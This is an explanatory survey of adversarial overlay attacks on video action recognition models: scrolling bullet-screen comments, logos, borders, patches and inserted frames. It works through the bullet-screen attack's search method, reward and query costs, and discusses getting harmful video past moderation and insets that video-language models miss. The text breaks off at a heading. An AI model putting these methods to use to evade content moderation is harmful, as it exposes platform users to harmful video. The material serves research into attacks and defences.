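# Adversarial text, logos and patches inserted into video to mislead action recognition models

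## How action recognition models work and how they can be fooled

An action recognition model takes a short video clip and names what people are doing in it by choosing one label from a fixed list, such as "playing violin" or "mopping floor". Such models have uses in content moderation, surveillance, sports analysis and video recommendation, and in some of these, someone could gain from a wrong label. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who wants to get a video past a moderation system.

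Overlaying a line of text, a logo or a small inset picture on a video can make a model mislabel it, while people watching still understand the scene. *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) used a few scrolling viewer comments. The comments covered less than 8% of the picture on average and changed the label on at least 90% of the test videos for each of three models.

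### From video to label

A computer represents a video as a four-dimensional array of numbers: frames, height, width and colour channels. The three channels are red, green and blue, and in ordinary 8-bit video each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. A clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels holds 16 × 224 × 224 × 3 values, or about 2.4 million.

Most models process a small sample of a video's frames. Clips in UCF-101, a widely used test collection, average 7.21 seconds at 25 frames per second (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012, *UCF101*), or about 180 frames, of which a model may take 16. Some systems spread the 16 evenly over the video. Others take 16 in a row, or 0.64 seconds of footage, and repeat this for several stretches. An overlay that appears only on skipped frames does not affect the output.

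Preprocessing then shrinks the frames to the network's input size and often crops their edges. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) resized each frame to 128 by 171 pixels and at test time kept only a central square of 112 by 112. This crop discards 43% of the picture, so a logo in the corner might never reach the network.

From what remains, the network computes one raw score for each action on its list. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

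p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), summed over all actions k,

where z(c) is the raw score for action c. Suppose there are only three actions, with scores of 5, 3 and 1. The shares come out at 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and the model outputs the first action. If the second score now rises from 3 to 5.1, the label flips, even though the score for the true action has not moved. Note also that the shares add up to 1 for any input whatsoever, including a clip that shows none of the listed actions. When a system processes several stretches of one video, it usually averages their shares and picks the largest.

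### Three families of models

The families differ mainly in how they handle time. LRCN, introduced by Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014) in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, treats a video as a series of still images. It runs each frame through a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image to detect local patterns such as edges, then combines these into larger patterns. The output for each frame goes in order into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one frame to the next. Learned gates control how much of the old state the LSTM keeps at each step. The model outputs class probabilities at every frame and averages them over the clip.

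Tran and colleagues used 3D filters, which span several frames as well as height and width. An ordinary image filter run over a stack of frames produces a single flat image, so the order of the frames is lost after one layer. A 3D filter instead produces another stack. In tests on UCF-101, the team compared filters one, three, five and seven frames deep. Filters three frames deep performed best, and those one frame deep were clearly the worst. The team's C3D network uses 3 × 3 × 3 filters throughout.

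3D networks have many parameters, and in 2014 there was not much labelled video to train them on. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) got around this by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They "inflated" its filters by copying each one N times along the time axis and dividing the copies by N. The inflated network responds to a video of one repeated photograph as the original network did to the photograph, and it can then be trained on real video. The full version of this model, called I3D, adds a second network that works on optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames.

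Video transformers use self-attention instead of sliding filters. In *ViViT*, Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) cut a clip into small blocks, called tokens, and the network updates each token with a weighted mix of the others. With full self-attention, distant parts of the picture can influence each other from the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network they can do so only after several layers. Relating every token to every other takes a lot of computation. Blocks of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 tokens for a frame of 224 by 224 (*Rethinking Video ViTs*, 2022), so 16 frames make 3,136 tokens and almost ten million pairs. Arnab and colleagues also built versions that need less computation because they relate tokens within each frame first and then across time.

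### Datasets, and which models lead now

Studies of attacks often use the same three collections of labelled clips. The sizes below come from *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017). The accuracies below come from Carreira and Zisserman, who trained and tested each type of network on each collection, using colour frames without optical flow.

| Dataset | Actions | Clips | Source videos | Frame network + LSTM | C3D-like | I3D |
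|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 (2011) | 51 | 6,766 | 3,312 | 36.0% | 24.3% | 49.8% |
| UCF-101 (2012) | 101 | 13,320 | 2,500 | 81.0% | 51.6% | 84.5% |
| Kinetics-400 (2017) | 400 | 306,245 | 306,245 | 63.3% | 56.1% | 71.1% |

UCF-101 has less variety than its clip count suggests because many clips come from the same video, with the same person and background. Kay and colleagues found seven clips of one person brushing their hair. HMDB-51 mixes film scenes with web video. Kinetics-400 uses only one clip of about ten seconds from each YouTube video, and at least three paid annotators had to confirm the action before a clip was included. The collection averaged about 766 clips per action at release but had shrunk to 683 by October 2020, according to *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020).

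Each clip in the Kinetics dataset has only one label, even if it shows two of the listed actions, such as texting while driving a car. If such a clip is labeled "driving a car" and an overlay changes the model's output to "texting", the attack counts as a success even though both labels are correct.

The models that Chen and colleagues attacked in 2021 were not strong. On UCF-101, their C3D reached 85.9% accuracy, their LRCN 64.9% and a model they call I3D-Slow 63.4%. On HMDB-51, the three reached 60.0%, 37.4% and 34.9%, so LRCN and I3D-Slow misclassified most videos even without an attack. The team tested attacks only on videos that the models had classified correctly. Two of the names can also mislead. I3D-Slow is the half of a later network, SlowFast, that runs at a low frame rate and mostly captures what a scene looks like. For "C3D", the paper cites a 2018 study of 3D networks by other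 researchers, which probably partly explains why the model's accuracy is so far above the C3D-like figure in the table.

Transformers have since taken the lead. In the 2026 VCR-Bench results on Kinetics-400, UniFormerV2 scored 86.7% on unaltered videos and VideoMAEv2 84.1%, while R(2+1)D, an older 3D convolutional network, scored 47.0%. Plinskiy and colleagues used a fixed sample of 100 videos, so the gap between the top two amounts to two or three clips and their order means little. *UniFormerV2* (2022) and *VideoMAE V2* (2023) both report 90.0% for their best versions, which take 64 frames at higher resolution.

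Nor does the VCR-Bench results table cover every strong model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InternVideo-Next*, compared several transformers by freezing each network and training only a small classifier on top. The largest InternVideo2 scored 88.8% on Kinetics-400 in this test, their own much smaller model 88.4%, and a large VideoMAEv2 82.8%. It seems fair to say that a good model in 2026 names the action correctly in 85 to 90% of Kinetics clips, given one guess. (Video-language models, which answer questions about a video in text, are a different kind of system.)

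### Adversarial examples and patches

A model that is highly accurate on ordinary video may still fail on video that somebody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the classic case, the alteration is too small for a person to see, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the term that way. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the slight change to an image that would most increase the network's error, and found changes that people could hardly perceive. The same change often fooled a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

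Researchers call this kind of change a norm-bounded perturbation. A norm is a measure of the size of a change, and the attacker must keep it below some limit ε. The most common choice looks only at the largest change to any single value:

max |x′ − x| ≤ ε,

where x is the original and x′ the altered version. VCR-Bench sets ε at 8/255 for attacks that use a model's internals, which means 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The attacker may touch every pixel in every frame but can only nudge each one.

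In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may change only a limited region of the image, but the pixels there can take any value. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a printable sticker this way. They optimised its pixels over many photographs, with the sticker at random positions, sizes and angles, so that it would work in new scenes. In their demonstration, an image classifier labels a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, the label becomes "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in for comparison, was much less effective than the optimised patches.

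Some arithmetic shows how different the two rules are. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values.

- With a norm-bounded perturbation of 8 levels, all 150,528 values may change, but a value of 128 has to stay between 120 and 136.
- With a patch over 5% of the frame, about 2,500 pixels may change and the other 47,700 or so stay exactly as they were. Inside the patch, black can become white, a change of 255 levels.

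The patch covers 5% of the frame and can change each value there by up to 255 levels. Averaged over the whole frame, that is at most 12.75 levels per value, only moderately more than the perturbation's limit of 8. But that limit applies to each value separately, and the patch can change a single value by about 32 times as much. A model trained to withstand changes of 8 levels therefore has no guarantee against the patch. Brown and colleagues made the same point about the defences of their day, nearly all of which assumed small changes.

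Brown and colleagues argued that a visible patch can still work because many systems run without a person checking each input, and people who do notice a strange sticker may take it for art. But a garish sticker floating in a video would look odd to most viewers, so an attacker who expects people to watch would do better with something they are used to seeing on screen.

### Bullet-screen comments

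On some video sites, viewers' comments fly across the picture. They are called bullet-screen comments (*danmaku* in Japanese, *danmu* in Chinese) because they resemble a barrage of gunfire. The Japanese site Niconico introduced them in 2006. The Chinese sites AcFun and Bilibili followed around 2008 and 2009, and larger platforms such as iQiyi, Youku and Tencent Video added them later.

When a viewer types a comment two minutes and ten seconds into a video, the site shows it to everyone who later reaches that point, so comments written months apart cross the screen together. People use them to joke, to warn that something shocking is about to happen, and to share amateur translations of foreign dialogue. Many viewers like the feeling of watching with others. At popular moments the comments can cover the whole picture, and some platforms use image recognition to keep them off people's faces.

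Chen and colleagues disguised their attack as moving comments because an audience like this will not find a few lines of moving text suspicious. They argue that viewers are less sensitive to comments than to the plain rectangles of earlier patch attacks. As support, they show an example frame that they ran through software that predicts where people look. The software highlights a white square but not comments of the same total area, which is rather thin evidence about how real viewers would react. The disguise also depends on the audience, since moving comments on videos never caught on much outside China and Japan.

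Video players draw bullet-screen comments as a separate layer, so viewers can switch them off or change their speed and transparency. A model that processes the uploaded file would never receive that layer. Chen and colleagues write their comments into the pixels of the video, so the model receives them and viewers can't switch them off. A regular user who had turned comments off might well wonder why four were still moving across the screen.

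## What counts as an inserted-content attack, and what the attacker is assumed to know

An inserted-content attack changes a model's output by adding something visible to a limited region of a video. A definition from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, fits most attacks of this kind. It uses two arrays. One is a mask, M, with a 1 for every pixel that the attacker takes over and a 0 for every other pixel. The other, δ, holds the attacker's colours. The altered video is

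x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · δ,

where x is the original video and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays exactly as it was. Where the mask is 1, the attacker's colour replaces it, and that colour can be anything.

The attacker then tries to keep the region small:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₀ while F(x′) is a label that the attacker wants,

where F(x′) is the model's output for the altered video. The symbol ‖·‖₀ stands for a count of the changed entries. A pixel that gets one level brighter costs as much as a pixel that goes from black to white, which a norm limit would forbid.

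The mask has a separate layer for each frame, so an overlay can move across the picture or appear in only some frames. The count is taken over the whole video, so it is the same whether an overlay covers 4% of every frame or 16% of every fourth frame.

Real attacks often use only part of this freedom. In the bullet-screen attack, Chen and colleagues fixed the colour of the letters and searched only for good positions and for opacities between about half and full. A half-transparent letter lets some of the original show through, but its pixels still count as fully changed.

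The formula does not require the overlay to look like ordinary content or to leave the scene understandable to people. A black rectangle over the violin would satisfy it, though a viewer might then be no better than the model at identifying what the person is playing. Keeping the overlay small makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, so that F(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and succeeds only if F(x′) = t. On UCF-101, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 100 labels. Targeted attacks tend to need to cover more of the video. Against a C3D network on UCF-101, the patches of Jiang and colleagues covered an average of 4.1% of the video in untargeted attacks and 18.7% in targeted ones.

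Someone who wants to get a violent video past a moderation system has a goal between those of targeted and untargeted attacks. They need the model to output a harmless label, but they don't care which one. A change from "punching" to "kicking" counts as a successful untargeted attack but is useless to them, so untargeted results may overstate the danger to moderation.

### What "stealthy" can mean

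Researchers often describe these attacks as stealthy or inconspicuous, which may mean any of three things: people cannot see the change, which is the aim of norm-bounded perturbations; they could see it but are unlikely to notice it; or they notice it but find it unremarkable, as with a channel's logo in the corner. Inserted text, logos and patches are visible, so they can be stealthy only in the second or third sense.

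A researcher could find out whether an overlay draws the eye by tracking viewers' eye movements or asking them afterwards what they noticed. To find out whether it arouses suspicion, the researcher would have to ask people who noticed it what they thought of it. The saliency software that Chen and colleagues used gives only indirect evidence about whether an overlay draws the eye, and none about whether it arouses suspicion.

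The size of a change is a poor guide to how noticeable it is. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) applied one uniform tint to each frame, making the video flicker slightly. They made two versions of the same juggling clip, both of which fooled the model. In the first, the tint averaged 2.97% of the full brightness range but changed abruptly from frame to frame. In the second, it averaged 7.45% but changed smoothly, and they report that this version was less noticeable.

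Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested a different attack, *StyleFool*, which alters the colours and textures of whole videos, and recruited 160 people online to judge the results. Of the responses to altered videos, 51% were positive about how natural they looked, against 57% for the originals. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so a small real difference may well exist. In a second test, participants compared altered and original videos and judged which were real. About 32% got it right, 31% got it exactly wrong, and 25% thought both were real, so participants who chose between them did about as well as chance.

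This is decent evidence that viewers could not pick out the altered videos. It doesn't apply to overlays, because viewers can see a logo. A comparable study of inserted text or logos would have to measure whether viewers find them suspicious.

### Borderline cases

An adversarial border is an unusual case that still meets the definition, because it surrounds the picture instead of covering part of it. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) added a thin coloured border around every frame. They optimised one border over many training videos, with full access to the model's internals, and then used it on every test video. The model, a 3D convolutional network that takes frames of 112 by 112 pixels, correctly labelled 85.95% of UCF-101 test clips without a border. The table gives its accuracy with borders of different widths and the share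 of the enlarged frame that each border takes up.

| Border width | Share of enlarged frame | Black border | Random noise | Optimised border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 3.5% | 84.94% | 82.57% | 65.77% |
| 2 pixels | 6.8% | 84.73% | 80.53% | 22.12% |
| 3 pixels | 9.9% | 84.75% | 81.11% | 9.45% |
| 4 pixels | 12.9% | 84.59% | 79.74% | 2.05% |

A black border barely lowers the model's accuracy, so the attack's effect comes from the choice of colours. The widest optimised border brings accuracy close to random guessing among 101 labels.

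The border occupies a limited region and its pixels can take any value, so this is an inserted-content attack. The border covers none of the original picture, so a measure of covered area would be zero, even though the attacker supplies 13% of the model's input. In a related attack on photographs, *Sparse-RS* (2020) instead overwrites the outermost pixels, about 3 to 5% of the total.

Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, also define the border with a mask, and they group it with rectangular patches. They found that a model trained to resist one attack in a group gained some resistance to others in the same group, but usually little to attacks outside it, such as norm-bounded noise. This suggests that the grouping reflects how models respond to the attacks as well as how the attacks look. A multicoloured border may not pass for ordinary content,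 though, because viewers are much more used to black bars around a video.

A logo can also carry optimised noise. *LogoStyleFool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) places a restyled logo near a corner of the video and then adjusts its pixels slightly, within a norm limit. The attack fits the definition because the limit applies only to changes from the logo, so pixels in that region can differ from the original video by any amount. The noise makes the results harder to interpret. In targeted attacks on a C3D network, the logo alone succeeded on 8 to 9% of UCF-101 videos and the logo with noise on 49 to 58%, so most of the success came from the noise rather than the visible logo.

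The flickering attack falls outside the definition because it changes every pixel, so its mask would have to cover everything, though the attacker sets only 270 numbers for a 90-frame clip (a red, green and blue shift for each frame). The restyled videos of Cao, Xiao and colleagues fall outside for the same reason. Both can still be stealthy in the third sense. Pony and colleagues point out that viewers may mistake the flicker for a change in lighting.

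Videos with extra frames at the end are the hardest case to classify. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) appended a few frames, such as a black screen with the words "thanks for watching", and added norm-bounded noise to those frames only. (The lead author is a different Chen from the one behind the bullet-screen attack.) They argue that most people would take the frames for a normal ending. The inserted content is visible and looks ordinary, but it leaves every original frame intact and covers no part of the picture. In their example, the plain end screen leaves the label "bench press" unchanged, and only the added noise changes it to "surfing". It seems better to call this a norm-bounded attack with its noise hidden in inserted frames.

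### How much the attacker can see

Researchers distinguish attacks by what the attacker can learn about the model.

- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. The border and flicker attacks both need this.
- With score-based access, the attacker can submit videos and see the model's confidence scores. A small drop in the score for the correct label tells the attacker that a change helped, even if the label stays the same.
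- With decision-based access, the attacker sees only the winning label. Most small changes to an overlay then produce no visible effect at all.

People call the last two black-box attacks, as the attacker never looks inside the model.

Some studies assume limited score-based access, in which the attacker sees only the top label and its score. For an untargeted attack, this is nearly as useful as seeing every score, because the correct label stays on top until the attack succeeds and the attacker can watch its score fall. A targeted attack is much harder to guide, because the score of the desired label stays hidden until that label wins. Cao, Zhao and colleagues say that their attacker sees only the top score, but their formula for targeted attacks uses the desired label's score from the start. Their targeted results therefore seem to depend on more access than they state.

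Jiang and colleagues ran the bullet-screen attack on UCF-101 with and without access to the model's scores, using at most 10,000 queries per video. Without scores, the fooling rate fell from 70.9% to 59.4% on C3D and from 82.1% to 65.3% on TPN, a newer network. On Kinetics-400, it fell by about 9 points on C3D and did not fall on TPN. (Their C3D is a separately tested model, and even with scores the attack did worse on it than Chen and colleagues had reported.) Hiding the scores helps the defender somewhat, but the attack keeps most of its success rate.

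Their own method needs only the model's predicted label, not its scores. It starts with patches large enough to change the label, then repeatedly tries variations and keeps those that still change it while covering less area.

A real moderation system, however, may reveal less than a label. An uploader might learn only whether the video stayed up, perhaps hours later and perhaps after a person had looked at it. If so, even assuming decision-based access overstates what the attacker can learn.

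### What the attacker must be able to do

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can edit the file before the model receives it. This is reasonable for someone who uploads their own video, the case Żołna and colleagues have in mind, but much less so for a surveillance camera, where the attacker stands in front of the lens and has no access to the recording. Pony and colleagues avoided the need to edit the file by producing their flicker with a coloured LED bulb in the room. An attacker could also hold up a printed sign, but scrolling comments have no obvious physical equivalent.

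The attacker also needs many queries. The bullet-screen attack took between 949 and 4,273 queries per video on average, depending on the model and dataset. At one query per second, that is 16 to 71 minutes. At one upload per minute, it is between 16 hours and three days, and a platform might well notice thousands of nearly identical videos from one account. Cao, Xiao and colleagues allowed up to 300,000 queries per video, which would take almost seven months at one per minute. They set a limit because, they argue, a query-based attack with unlimited attempts always succeeds.

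An attacker can make fewer queries to the target model by testing overlays on a copy of it or on a similar model. The adversarial border needs no queries for a new video, because the attacker prepares it once and reuses it. Both approaches assume that the attacker has white-box access or that an overlay made for one model will also work on another.

Finally, the overlay has to still work after any processing between the upload and the model. Resizing weakens fine detail more than larger features. Żołna and colleagues tested resizing on photographs. A border one pixel wide cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.13% to 10.53%, but accuracy recovered to 56.12% when they shrank the bordered photograph back to the original size. With a border four pixels wide, the same shrinking raised accuracy only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

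Cropping can be more drastic. The central crop that Tran and colleagues used for C3D removes 8 pixels each from the top and bottom of the resized frame and about 29 from each side, so it would remove a border four pixels wide at that size.

Video compression discards fine detail too. In *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) expected it to filter out much of the noise in ordinary adversarial examples. When they tried such examples on a commercial Google service, the attacks failed. Large letters and logos should survive compression better, though the slight noise inside an optimised logo might not.

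An attacker who adds a different perturbation to each frame also needs to know which frames the model will use and in what order. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) points out that the attacker cannot know in advance where the model's clips begin and end in a live stream. Pony and colleagues made a version of their flicker that works from any starting point. Its fooling rate was 83.1%, compared with 93.0% for the synchronised version, and it needed a somewhat stronger tint.

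A logo that stays in one place avoids this difficulty because it looks the same in whichever frames the model takes, but scrolling comments change position from frame to frame. Chen and colleagues added scrolling comments to the 16 frames that the model received, and their fooling rates are for those frames.

### The Google study

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain from knowing which frames a system uses. They attacked Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API, a commercial service that labels the contents of videos. In their first study, *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) took three of Google's sample videos and inserted a photograph once every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second. They tried photographs of a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop.

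In all 12 combinations, the service labelled the video as if it contained only the photograph. It labelled a video about animals "Audi", with 98% confidence, when the car photograph was inserted. To change the labels for every scene as well, the team had to insert the photograph once per second.

The longer follow-up explains why this worked. The team made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same picture of a building. When they replaced the first frame of each second with a picture of a car, all the labels were about cars. When they instead replaced the second frame, or the frame at any later position in each second, all the labels were about buildings. They concluded that the service labelled videos using only the first frame of each second.

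The attacker could then make the insertion fainter, since a blend of 75% original frame and 25% car still produced only car labels. The attack failed when the car image replaced frames at random positions. Even with two car frames per second, the labels mostly matched the original video and none were about cars. The team noted that a service could get the same protection by sampling frames at random.

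This is not an inserted-content attack in the sense defined above. The photographs filled whole frames, and the service labelled objects and scenes rather than choosing from a list of actions. More importantly, the recognition model correctly reported a car when it received unblended photographs of one. The weakness was the service's predictable choice of frames. The study does support the assumption that an outsider can use queries alone to work out how a commercial system samples video. Both sets of tests date from spring 2017, and Google may have changed the sampling since.

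The method's stealth is also questionable. Hosseini and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in a picture, and at 25 frames per second each frame lasts only 40 milliseconds. But viewers who can't identify the picture may still notice a flash every second.

### Insets that video-language models miss

Video-language models have a related weakness. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, placed a small but clearly visible inset with harmful content in the corner of every frame of otherwise harmless videos. They directly asked five open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, whether the video contained that type of content. The models usually answered no.

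This attacker sends no queries and optimises nothing. Cao, Song and colleagues attribute the failures partly to these models' compression of each frame, which blurs small regions, and partly to the text-generating part of the model, which makes too little use of the visual information. For other insertions, which appear only briefly, they also blame sparse sampling, because many models sample only 8 to 32 frames, however long the video is.

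The attacker here wants the inset to have no effect on the model's output, whereas the comment and logo attacks need a small overlay to dominate it. Both are possible because the comments and logos come from a long search for something that sways a particular model, while the inset is ordinary footage. The inset's lack of effect therefore doesn't show that small overlays are harmless, nor does the success of the comment and logo attacks show that models generally give such overlays too much weight.

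### How studies measure an attack

The main measure is the fooling rate, which is the attack's success rate on videos that the model labelled correctly beforehand. A weak model can therefore have a high fooling rate based on relatively few videos. For example, LRCN had an accuracy of 37.4% on HMDB-51, and the bullet-screen attack had a fooling rate of 99.0% against it. In 100 random clips, the attack would turn about 37 correct labels into wrong ones, and the model would mislabel the other 63 even without the attack.

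Żołna and colleagues report accuracy instead of a fooling rate, but a minimum fooling rate can be calculated from their figures. The model classified 85.95% of clips correctly before the attack and 2.05% with the widest border. At most 2.4% of the originally correct labels survived, so the fooling rate was at least 97.6%.

Occluded area is the average percentage of the video's pixels that the overlay covers:

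occluded area = covered pixels / (frames × height × width),

averaged over all videos. Suppose that the frames are 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 pixels each. An overlay of 8% then covers about 1,000 pixels per frame. That is a square of roughly 32 by 32, or a strip 9 pixels high across the full width. On a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080, the same strip would be 86 pixels high, about the size of a large subtitle. Four comments that share the area would get about 250 of the 1,000 pixels each.

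An average like this does not show where the overlay is. An 8% overlay along the bottom edge may cover only grass, while one in the middle could hide a person's hands and whatever they are holding. Researchers therefore also report the occluded area in the salient region, the part of the picture where software predicts that people will look. In the bullet-screen attack on C3D with UCF-101, the comments covered 7.5% of the video and 2.5% of the salient region. The second figure is low partly because, when the search found several successful versions of a video, Chen and colleagues kept the one that covered the least of the salient region.

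The average query number is how many times the attacker submits a version of the video to the model, averaged over videos. It is hard to interpret without the fooling rate. Cao, Zhao and colleagues compared their logo attack with an older one that uses semi-transparent watermarks. In targeted attacks on C3D, the watermark attack averaged 824 queries, compared with about 26,000 for the logo attack. But the watermark attack succeeded on 2% of the videos, and its query count was low mainly because the search tended to stall early.

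## The bullet-screen comment attack, step by step

Chen and colleagues presented their attack in 2022 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. A small neural network, called the agent, chooses positions and opacities for a few comments. A program draws the comments onto the video and submits the result to the target model. The agent adjusts its next choices according to the model's score for the correct action, so the attacker needs score-based access.

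### Drawing the comments

An image captioning model, a network that describes a picture in a sentence, generates the comment. Given the first frame of a violin video, it might return "a man is playing a violin". This gives each video its own text without anyone having to write it. Chen and colleagues don't try to choose misleading words, and the search never changes the wording. An accurate caption may even name the right action, so the meaning of the text is probably not what fools the action recognition model.

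In the printed algorithm, all the comments on a video share one caption, so a viewer would see the same English sentence four times. This doesn't look much like an audience joking and reacting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since turned to emoji in *Bullet-Screen-Emoji Attack With Temporal Difference Noise for Video Action Recognition*.

The agent chooses three values for each comment:

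- u, the horizontal position of its left edge in the first frame, from −w to W
- v, its vertical position, from 0 to H − h
- α, its opacity, from 127 to 255

W and H are the width and height of the frame, w is the width of the comment, and h is the height of its text. With m comments, the agent makes 3m choices, so four comments require 12.

The comments scroll from right to left by one pixel per frame, so a comment that starts at horizontal position u is at u − t after t frames. Over 16 frames it moves 15 pixels, or 13% of the width of a 112-pixel frame. How natural this looks depends on which 16 frames the model receives. If they are consecutive, a comment would cross the picture in about four and a half seconds at 25 frames per second. But a comment barely moves if the 16 frames are spread over a seven-second clip, because it travels only 15 pixels in that time. The paper's description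 of the sampling is consistent with both possibilities.

The range for u allows a comment to start outside the picture. At u = W, it starts just beyond the right edge, and 15 pixels of it are visible by the last frame. At u = −w, it starts just beyond the left edge and moves further away, so it never appears. The agent can keep some comments out of sight this way, so the number of comments is a maximum.

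In a frame of 112 by 112 pixels, a comment 130 pixels wide and 9 high can have 243 horizontal positions, 104 vertical positions and 129 opacities, or about 3.3 million combinations. Four such comments have roughly 10²⁶. An attacker can try only a few thousand of these, so either the search must use failed attempts to choose later ones, or a great many arrangements must work.

To draw a comment, the program blends the colour of the text with the video:

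new value = (p · α + x · (255 − α)) / 255,

where x is the original value of the pixel and p is the colour of the text. The comments are white, so p is 255.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100. At the lowest setting, α = 127, the new value is (255 × 127 + 100 × 128) / 255, or about 177. At the highest, α = 255, the original value has no effect and the new value is 255. The paper calls α "transparency", but it measures opacity, since a higher α makes the text more solid.

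By the same formula, a pixel of value x brightens by (255 − x) · α / 255, so the effect depends on the background. At α = 127, a dark pixel of 20 rises by about 117 levels, while a bright pixel of 240 rises by only about 7. White text over a pale sky therefore has little effect at any opacity, and the agent has to find places where the letters change the pixels substantially.

### How the agent chooses

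The agent is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one choice to the next, just as the LSTM in LRCN carries it from frame to frame. Its internal state is only 30 numbers, and one more layer turns this state into a probability for each possible value of the next choice.

The agent draws one value at random according to these probabilities and feeds it back into the LSTM before making the next choice. The position of the second comment can therefore depend on where the first one went, which helps keep them apart. After 12 rounds, the agent has a complete arrangement of four comments.

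The agent also multiplies the probabilities of its 12 choices to get P, the probability of producing this exact arrangement. The learning step below uses P.

### The reward

Every arrangement earns a reward, which the agent tries to make as high as possible:

r = log(1 − s) − λ · overlap,

where s is the target model's score for the correct action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap is the area that the comments share divided by the total area that they cover. The weight λ sets how much the overlap matters, and Chen and colleagues settled on 0.001.

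Take two arrangements that both have an overlap of 0.1. In the first, the model still gives the correct action a score of 0.9:

r = log(0.1) − 0.001 × 0.1 = −2.3026 − 0.0001 = −2.3027.

In the second, the score has fallen to 0.2:

r = log(0.8) − 0.001 × 0.1 = −0.2231 − 0.0001 = −0.2232.

The drop in the score adds about 2.08 to the reward, and the overlap subtracts 0.0001. Even comments that lie exactly on top of each other would subtract only 0.001, which the agent can offset by lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.8999. The reward therefore gives the agent practically no reason to keep the comments apart.

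A separate stopping rule is the main safeguard against overlapping comments. The search succeeds only when it finds an arrangement that changes the label without any overlap. An arrangement that fools the model but has overlapping comments counts as a failure, and the search continues until it succeeds or runs out of queries.

The logarithm helps the agent detect slight progress early in the search, when the model is almost certain of the correct action. Lowering the model's score for that action from 0.99 to 0.98 raises the reward by 0.69, while lowering it from 0.20 to 0.19 raises it by only 0.012.

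The reward does not depend on which wrong action's score rises, so the attack is untargeted. A targeted version would have to reward a higher score for the desired label instead.

### Learning from 500 guesses at a time

Without white-box access, the agent cannot calculate how moving a comment by one pixel would change the reward. Chen and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that needs only samples and their rewards. The agent proposes a batch of 500 arrangements, the target model scores all 500 videos, and the agent's parameters then move in the direction

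(1/500) · Σ r · ∇ log P, summed over the batch.

∇ log P is the change in the agent's parameters that would most increase the probability of proposing this arrangement again. Training multiplies this change by the arrangement's reward, so a positive reward makes the agent more likely to propose the arrangement and a negative reward makes it less likely.

The rewards are never positive, since 1 − s is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most 0. Each arrangement the agent tries therefore becomes less likely to be chosen again, but bad arrangements receive larger penalties. In the example above, the penalty for the arrangement that left the score at 0.9 is about ten times the penalty for the one that lowered it to 0.2. The probabilities for each choice must add up to 1, so the probability that bad arrangements lose goes to better ones.

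The algorithm handles one video at a time. Training the agent on that video is the attack, so every guess the agent makes counts as a query. Against C3D on UCF-101, the attack uses an average of 4,273 queries, or eight or nine batches, so the agent is updated only a few times.

On the weaker models it gets even fewer. Against I3D-Slow on HMDB-51, the average was 949 queries, which is less than two full batches. The first batch comes from an agent that has not yet learnt anything, so many of those videos must have fallen to what were practically random guesses. (Random placement with the same number of tries did almost as well on that model, though it did clearly worse on C3D.)

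Jiang and colleagues also kept the white comments but replaced the agent with the evolutionary search from their patch attack. When both methods could see only the winning label of C3D on UCF-101, the evolutionary version fooled the model on 65.3% of videos with 1,229 queries on average, and the original on 59.4% with 4,821. The occluded area was almost the same. REINFORCE relies on graded rewards, so it isn't surprising that it uses queries less efficiently when the scores are hidden.

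Drawing the comments also takes computing time. A batch of 500 videos, each with 16 frames and four comments, requires drawing text 32,000 times, and scoring the videos together requires holding all 500 in memory. Jiang and colleagues measured the resources used by 10,000 queries on one video and found that their own patch attack used about a seventh as much memory as the comment attack.

### Tuning

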